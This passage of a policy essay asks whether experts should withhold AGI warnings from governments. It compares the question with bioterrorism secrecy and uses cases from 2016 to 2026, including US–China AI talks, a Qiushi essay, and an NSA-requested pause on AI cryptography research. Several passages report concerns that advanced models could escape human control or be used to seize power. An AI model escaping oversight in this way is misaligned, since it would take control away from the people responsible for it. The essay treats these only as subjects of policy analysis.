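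The new name makes Trump's later remarks difficult to interpret. On 6 November he said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). Under his order, the term could mean a machine far more capable than any person or a simple program, such as one that sorts email.

Trump was also negotiating with China. In late September, during a visit by Xi Jinping, the two presidents had agreed to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. But the next day Trump said that they would do "some joint guardrails".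 *Trump on superintelligence*, by jacquesthibs (2026), who follows Chinese AI policy, collects this and other remarks, and its title quotes Trump's worry that superintelligence "may be too super". Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

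In about two months, Trump went from calling the concerns a hoax to promising guardrails. None of his reported remarks show that a warning changed his mind. He may have become worried after a summer of incidents, or he may have wanted an agreement with Xi and seen AI safety as a convenient subject. China's short official record of the meeting added little.

### Chips and export lists

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump and Xi held hands and hugged briefly but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Washington had also introduced new curbs on AI chips, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected to test the two countries' improved relations.

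Tightening the controls needed no new warning about AGI, because the United States had been limiting China's access to advanced chips since 2022.

China had restricted some AI exports even earlier, during a dispute over the video app TikTok rather than AGI. In August 2020, it added several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation algorithms, to its list of controlled exports while Trump was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business.

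### One sentence in Qiushi

On 16 November, *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) online. Qing warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

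The warning is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a paragraph about faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that might start a war by mistake. Much of the rest is about the slowness of international negotiations, the small share of AI that poorer countries control, and the harm done by one-sided export controls, which the essay attributes to "individual countries" without naming the United States. jacquesthibs noted that the essay does not call for slowing AI down, that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can have a looser meaning.

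People have built too much on one sentence from Ayman al-Zawahiri, so some caution about this one is sensible, though it has more support. *Qiushi*'s *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026) repeated it word for word on 27 November. A companion piece the same day, *Qiushi*'s *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), called for safety limits that nobody may cross and for AI to remain under human control. It described a full agreement between rival powers as out of reach for now, and proposed starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, to build trust.

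The essay cites the models' behaviour as its reason for alarm, and it appeared four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its vocabulary comes from older writing. The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Western writers had warned about one for decades before a party journal used the idea to argue for human control and international cooperation. Chinese companies were less cautious. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, one of the leading laboratories, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

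### Racing and regulating at once

A rough classification of the main episodes shows which causes went with which responses:

| Episode | Main prompt | Steps to compete | Steps to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Product | South Korean research fund, momentum for China's plan | None |
| White House reports, 2016 | Rival's policy | China's national plan | Chinese promise to cooperate on rules |
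| Chip controls, 2022 | Rival's military | Limits on exports to China | None |
| ChatGPT, 2022–23 | Product | Politburo support for general AI | Chinese and European rules |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Safety warning | Little | Bletchley summit, British testing institute |
| Manhattan Project proposal, 2024 | Rival | Recommendation that Congress did not adopt | None |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Rival's product | Support for a race already under way | Bans on official devices |
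| Mythos, 2026 | Product and its maker's warning | Possible military interest | Order on access before release |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Accident | None visible | Chinese calls for human control |

A safety warning was the main prompt in only one of the nine cases and a contributing one in another, Mythos. Both led mostly to restraint. The competitive measures were mainly responses to products and to what one country believed about another. Warnings to officials about a rival, such as those from Aschenbrenner and the commission, encouraged racing, while warnings about the technology itself led to summits and tests or were ignored.

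Nine episodes is a small sample, and they are the ones people remember, so they have the same selection problem as the evidence about al-Qaeda. The best example of restraint comes from Britain, which had little hope of winning a race against the United States or China and so gave up less by favouring caution. The two countries that could win kept racing through almost every change in the argument. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, observes that three successive American administrations differed in emphasis but all saw China as their most important competitor in AI. Warnings about AGI became much louder over that period but seem to have done little to change that view.

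In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the claim that America must develop AI as fast as possible because China would never slow down. If he is right, the race rests partly on a mistake about the other side, as the American missile build-up of the late 1950s did, and more information would help correct that mistake.

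The table also understates the influence of warnings, because some of the products in it might not have existed without them. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 largely because he feared what might happen if Google controlled AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building it, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but several people's accounts of those years support his claim. The warnings influenced entrepreneurs long before they influenced any government, and the entrepreneurs then built the products that got governments' attention. An adviser would not have prevented this by keeping quiet around ministers.

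## Where the analogy between biology and AGI holds and where it fails

Biosecurity specialists worried about groups that wanted to kill people, had little money and had not settled on a weapon. Al-Qaeda in 1999 fitted that description well. People who favoured discretion about AGI worried about governments, which have different aims from terrorist groups and more money. A government may not need help finding the idea of AGI, especially if others are already publicising it. It may also be the only body that can prevent the harm. It might notice if experts went quiet, and it may have a better right than they do to decide who should know. Some of these differences weaken the case for silence, but others strengthen it.

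Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders varies from field to field. A habit that suits virologists could therefore be wrong for people advising on AI, which is a general reason to check each part of the analogy separately.

### What terrorists and states want

The best reason to think that warnings about AGI are safer than warnings about germs is that states don't usually want the harm being warned about. Ayman al-Zawahiri wanted to kill a lot of people, so a warning that germs would do that gave him a reason to use them. States usually want power, wealth or safety, so a minister who is told that AGI might escape control and kill everyone in the country has learned of a serious drawback.

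However, the drawback deters a minister only if he thinks holding back would reduce the danger. Suppose he believes that AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, and that a rival will certainly build it if he does not. Holding back would then leave the risk at 10% and give the rival the benefits of AGI. He has a reason to hold back only if he thinks the rival might do the same, or that one more competitor would make everybody more careless.

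AGI also appeals to many more people than germ weapons do. Very few groups have ever wanted to start an epidemic, and hardly anyone wants a mirror bacterium. But even a government with no hostile intentions would like a machine that could cure diseases and make the country rich. A warning about AGI therefore reaches fewer people who want to do harm, but far more who might do something dangerous for ordinary reasons.

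### Money, skill and conviction

Lewis and colleagues point out that even someone who knew exactly how to build a nuclear weapon would need roughly the resources of a state to do it, whereas one person who knows of a flaw in a bank's software can exploit it. Biological weapons fall somewhere in between. AGI, at least as companies have pursued it, is close to the nuclear end. Al-Qaeda started its biological weapons programme with a few thousand dollars, while the backers of Stargate talked of spending up to $500 billion on data centres, so a terrorist who hears that AGI would be decisive can do very little with that information.

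This is reassuring about terrorists but not about large governments. Al-Qaeda had conviction, but what it needed most was a competent microbiologist, which American warnings could not provide. A rich government can pay for the computers and hire the researchers, but it may lack the belief that AGI is worth the expense, and a persuasive briefing could supply that. Someone could therefore reasonably favour open discussion of bioterrorism and still be nervous about briefing the Pentagon about AGI.

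On the other hand, only a few governments could compete to build the most advanced AI. Most of the others could only regulate it, buy it, or press the leading countries to be careful. Telling them about AGI carries little risk of starting a race and might produce some useful diplomacy, as it did with Britain.

The cost barrier may also weaken, because computing gets cheaper and a thief who copies a finished model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) avoids the cost of training. So the comparison with nuclear weapons fits the first AGI better than later copies. Developers can keep the weights secret without withholding anything from ministers about what AGI might do.

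### Whether governments are still searching

By his own account, Zawahiri was still choosing a weapon when his enemies drew his attention to biological weapons, which he had overlooked. By 2026 every large government was already aware of AI, and American and Chinese officials had been reading each other's AI strategies for a decade.

Still, governments have to choose priorities as well as look for weapons, because they cannot prepare for every technology that enthusiasts promise. An expert who persuades a minister that AGI is the one to take seriously, and that it will arrive within five years, makes that choice much easier. The analogy with Zawahiri was therefore reasonable in 2014, when *Superintelligence* came out, but has become steadily worse since. Governments now mainly need to decide how much effort AGI deserves, and they can judge this partly by using AI products.

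### Other people's publicity

One person's silence makes little difference if everyone else is talking. AI companies tell investors that they are building AGI because saying so helps them raise money. Donald Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" across the federal government, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force".

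Al-Qaeda could also have learned about germ weapons from other sources, including the news from Tokyo. But many of the warnings in the 1990s came from American officials, and a president could have told them to talk less. Nobody has the authority to tell AI companies in several countries to stop advertising.

Supporters of discretion can reply that some speakers are much more persuasive than others. A minister may discount a chief executive's talk of superintelligence as salesmanship but believe a scientist who has nothing to sell and would prefer that nobody built it. Leo Szilard recruited Albert Einstein for a similar reason, since Roosevelt was more likely to read a letter from Einstein. If credible people are rare, their silence could matter even when many others are talking about AGI. This argument was stronger before 2023. Since then, several of the most eminent researchers in the field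 have publicly warned governments, so a scientist who stays silent would be withholding an opinion that ministers can already get from someone better known.

### The government that might race is also the one that could regulate

Selective disclosure works for biologists when the defenders and the attackers are different people. A health ministry can buy vaccine without showing a television audience how little of a pathogen an attack would require.

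With AGI, the people who could reduce the danger are often the same people who could increase it. The American government could require AI companies to slow down, inspect their laboratories and negotiate a treaty with China. It could also take over the companies' work and race China to finish it. An adviser cannot explain the problem only to the officials who would choose to regulate. Approaching a cautious department helps a little, but officials talk to each other, and the department with the largest budget is likely to be the military one.

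This may be the most important difference between AGI and bioterrorism, and it makes both speaking and silence more dangerous. Speaking is riskier than it was for the biologists because no audience is safe. Silence is riskier because it leaves the main defender uninformed. American officials could have said less to the public about anthrax and defended the country just as well, but there will be no treaty on AGI if nobody tells governments about it.

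Mirror life is a closer comparison to AGI than the al-Qaeda case is, because the biologists most likely to make a mirror cell were also the people who had to agree not to. Warning them worked well, but they had little to lose by agreeing, while a government that gave up AGI might lose a great deal.

Someone who favors silence could also argue that protection against AGI does not depend on governments alone. Companies can test their own models and fund safety research without government help, and in the early 2010s a few dozen academics could make progress on the subject with almost no official interest. Silence therefore did less harm then than it does now, when the proposed remedies include inspections, limits on computing power and agreements between rivals, which private researchers cannot provide.

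### Whether anyone would notice the silence

Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on uranium had stopped appearing, but a biologist who throws out a virus stock without telling anyone leaves no such gap. Discretion about AGI looks more like the biologist's case, because a government cannot easily notice that somebody has decided not to ask for a meeting.

Some people who favoured discretion about AGI, including Brian Tomasik, Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace, discussed the case for it in public essays. An intelligence analyst who read them would learn both that AGI might be decisive and that informed people had thought about not mentioning it. The second fact makes the first more believable. A group that wants to be discreet also has to explain its reasons to new recruits, and the explanation is usually more interesting than the information the group wants to withhold.

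If ministers discover that experts deliberately kept them ignorant about AGI, they may stop trusting those experts just when AGI arrives and good advice is most valuable. The biological case carried no equivalent risk, because Al-Qaeda had no working relationship with American biodefence officials to damage.

### Who has the right to keep quiet

When biologists argued about bird flu, a government board gave advice, journal editors could disagree, and outsiders could criticise both. The system was slow and clumsy, but most people involved knew who was deciding what. Discretion about AGI would leave the decision to private individuals whom nobody appointed, and its purpose would be to stop governments from making a choice those individuals expected to dislike.

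In defence of researchers who stay quiet, nobody has a duty to lobby ministers about everything. Scientists choose their own subjects, and an academic who would rather write about safety techniques than military power has done nothing improper. People who speak up have no mandate either. An enthusiast who persuades a president to start a crash programme also decides for everyone, and that decision is probably harder to undo.

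The most defensible form of discretion is only to avoid volunteering an opinion. An expert who plays down AGI when an official asks about it is deceiving someone responsible for public safety. Motives are also hard to check, because an employee of an AI company who avoids alarming the government would behave the same way whether he feared an arms race or regulation that would lower the value of his shares.

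### The biologists' rule, applied to states

The biologists' rule is that people can share easily discovered facts widely when the likely bad actors are few and sophisticated. This rule favours openness about AGI, because few governments could compete to build it, those governments employ many people to watch for important technologies, and it is not hard to work out that a machine as clever as a person would be powerful.

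Suppose six governments could afford to race to build AGI, and each has a 95% chance of recognising its importance without help. Publicity would then alert an average of only 0.3 more of them. It would also reach many other governments, researchers and voters who might help to restrain the six. The biosecurity argument for silence is a poor guide here because it concerns amateurs rather than superpowers.

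The best reply is that the rule accounts only for whether discovery happens, but in a race the date matters too. If all six governments would have noticed eventually, but publicity makes each start two years sooner, there are still six racers but twelve more government-years of racing.

Publicity might also bring in governments that would otherwise have stayed out. Suppose another twenty countries each have a 50% chance of noticing AGI on their own. Publicity would then add ten interested governments on average. Most could not build AGI alone, but a few might pool their money or back a company. In Stuart Armstrong's model, three extra teams can turn a safe race into a very dangerous one.

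The risk that talking about AGI will hasten a race depends partly on what the speaker says. Between 2016 and 2026, governments competed mainly in response to products and rivals, while warnings about the technology itself more often led to tests and summits. So an adviser who tells a president that China is about to build AGI is much more likely to hasten a race than one who explains that nobody knows how to control it.

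### Why Daniel Kokotajlo changed his mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, used to think that openness about AGI was harmful. He expected it to cause an intense race that somebody would win by neglecting safety or exploit to seize power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) explained why he had abandoned this view.

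He was writing about companies that hide an AGI they have already built, which differs from an adviser staying silent years earlier. He guessed that companies typically announced a new AI ability three to nine months after it first appeared internally, and he expected them to keep AGI secret for longer while they used it to build something better. Even so, several of his reasons also apply to discretion about AGI.

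He no longer believed that announcing a milestone would make rivals speed up, because he had come to think they would be racing about as fast as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out, whether or not the American public did. Secrecy of this kind keeps information from people who might object, but not from the rival. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

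Kokotajlo also thought he had paid too little attention to the concentration of power. Under secrecy, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to act on. He had once hoped to solve this by getting AGI to good people first, but now thought that even they would be tempted to abuse it. He predicted that a company's leaders would tell the president, because a president who already knew would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. If so, telling a government about AGI could prolong the secrecy.

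He proposed a compromise instead, in which companies would publish what their best internal models can do, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them, and explain in public why they believe they are not endangering anyone. They would keep the weights secret. He conceded that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thought people exaggerated this drawback, since China would already know most of it and arguments about safety would not speed it up.

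Kokotajlo's claim about rivals' speed is too strong if it applies to governments. Congress did not adopt the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI, and Trump later decided to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. A government racing as hard as it could would have made the opposite choice both times. Governments therefore still had room to speed up, so publicity could still do harm. Kokotajlo said he was not confident in his conclusions.

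More publicity could also lead governments to take control of AGI projects, which might make the race more hostile. Companies compete recklessly, but governments have militaries, and some have distrusted each other for generations. Each might therefore rush to use an AGI before its own scientists thought it was safe. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay expected that if developers went public and tried to give everybody a say, the American government would notice, take over and subvert the process.

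Government control also has some advantages. It could reduce the number of separate projects, leaving fewer chances for somebody to be careless. The United States and the Soviet Union competed fiercely in nuclear weapons but still cooperated to keep other countries from getting them. Sensible people disagree about whether a hostile race between two governments is safer than a commercial race among ten companies, and much of the dispute about publicity depends on that question.

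### How much a delay is worth

A simple calculation can separate these disagreements. Suppose silence delays governments' attention to AGI by *d* years. Each year of earlier attention would add *h* to the risk of catastrophe through racing and remove *g* through preparation, such as safety tests and treaties. If governments find out that experts kept silent, the loss of trust adds *c* to the risk. Silence pays only if

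*d* × (*h* − *g*) > *c*.

The numbers below are invented, and *h*, *g* and *c* are in percentage points of risk. The last column shows how much silence reduces the risk, and a negative number means silence increases it.

| Situation | *d* | *h* | *g* | *c* | Benefit of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments are unaware and inclined to race | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Others are already publicising AGI | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 |
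| Governments would prepare well | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| Discovery would badly damage trust | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |

In the first row, silence is a good policy. In the second, governments are just as inclined to race, but silence delays them by only three months, so it does more harm than good. With these values of *h*, *g* and *c*, silence would have to delay them by more than a year to be worthwhile.

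As the third row shows, every extra year of silence makes matters worse if preparation does more good than racing does harm. People who agree that AGI is dangerous and agree about how long silence would last can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to stay silent, because they expect governments to behave differently.

They may also be unsure about *h*. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, with the other numbers as in the first row, should expect racing to outweigh preparation by only 0.25 points a year. Over four years that comes to one point, which equals the loss from discovery, so this doubt about whether governments would race removes the entire three-point benefit of silence.

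The formula also treats discovery as certain. If discovery would mean a loss of five points and has a 20% chance of happening each year, the chance over four years is about 59% and the expected loss is about three points. Silence would still be better in the first row, but by one point instead of three. Even this overstates the benefit of silence, because discovery would also end the delay early.

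### Weak ciphers and a request to pause

In 2026 AI companies had to handle a more definite piece of dangerous information. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They said they were not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

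The companies disclosed selectively, telling the government but withholding the details from the public. Someone practising discretion about AGI might instead discuss it freely with other researchers and avoid telling the government.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency, then issued a public warning on 2 December. It urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not specify which systems the discoveries affected. A cryptography researcher told her that such a warning was "quite rare", so it would have been informative even with almost no other detail.

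A vague warning still helps attackers a little. Foreign codebreakers learned that a search for weaknesses would succeed and, from the companies' statement, that the post-quantum standards did not share them. But banks and software makers needed the same facts to know what to switch to. Foreign codebreaking agencies are few and sophisticated, and would probably have used AI to look for such weaknesses anyway. There is good reason to withhold the methods from criminals, who are numerous and mostly less skilled. The decision therefore fits the biologists' rule very well.

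Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their own moves to stronger encryption after the announcement. It also reports that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell dramatically.

Anthropic had been more open about attacks that threatened no system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two of these, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The company seems to have decided how open to be based on whether people were relying on the cryptography, which is easier to judge than whether a remark about AGI will interest a government minister.

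The NSA's request to stop the research was more controversial. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, although VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for people doing such work, and whether to require that it see significant findings first.

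In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, welcomed caution about disclosing discoveries but opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. But Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, similarly told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math".

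The best argument for a pause is that spies cannot steal an attack that nobody has found. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work. Their fear is reasonable, but a pause helps only until China finds the weaknesses itself. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause had already used up about two-thirds of Anthropic's lead. Meanwhile, its researchers could not look for other weaknesses that defenders needed to know about.

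The secret lasted only months. Companies and officials had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, and at the end of November the news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI had paused some of its work. The *New York Times* reported the NSA's role three days later. Three companies and several agencies were involved, so plenty of people could talk to a reporter, and the leak did not depend on an outsider like Flyorov noticing a gap in the published research.

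Cryptographers also had an advantage over anyone keeping quiet about AGI, because they had already designed a replacement for the weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish moving their systems to the replacement in the first half of 2027. Cryptographers need to keep quiet about the methods only until most defenders have switched. AGI has no tested replacement or patch, so nobody could say when silence about it would no longer be needed.

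OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide who should see cryptographic discoveries. The government has a much better claim to make that decision than a few private advisers would have to make a similar one about AGI. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and seeing a new attack early could help it do both.

VandeHei likened the agency's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He thought the handling of the encryption problem was smart and proactive. Kokotajlo, however, had predicted in 2025 that the White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts on AGI because each would be a security risk. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might now lose access to their own work.
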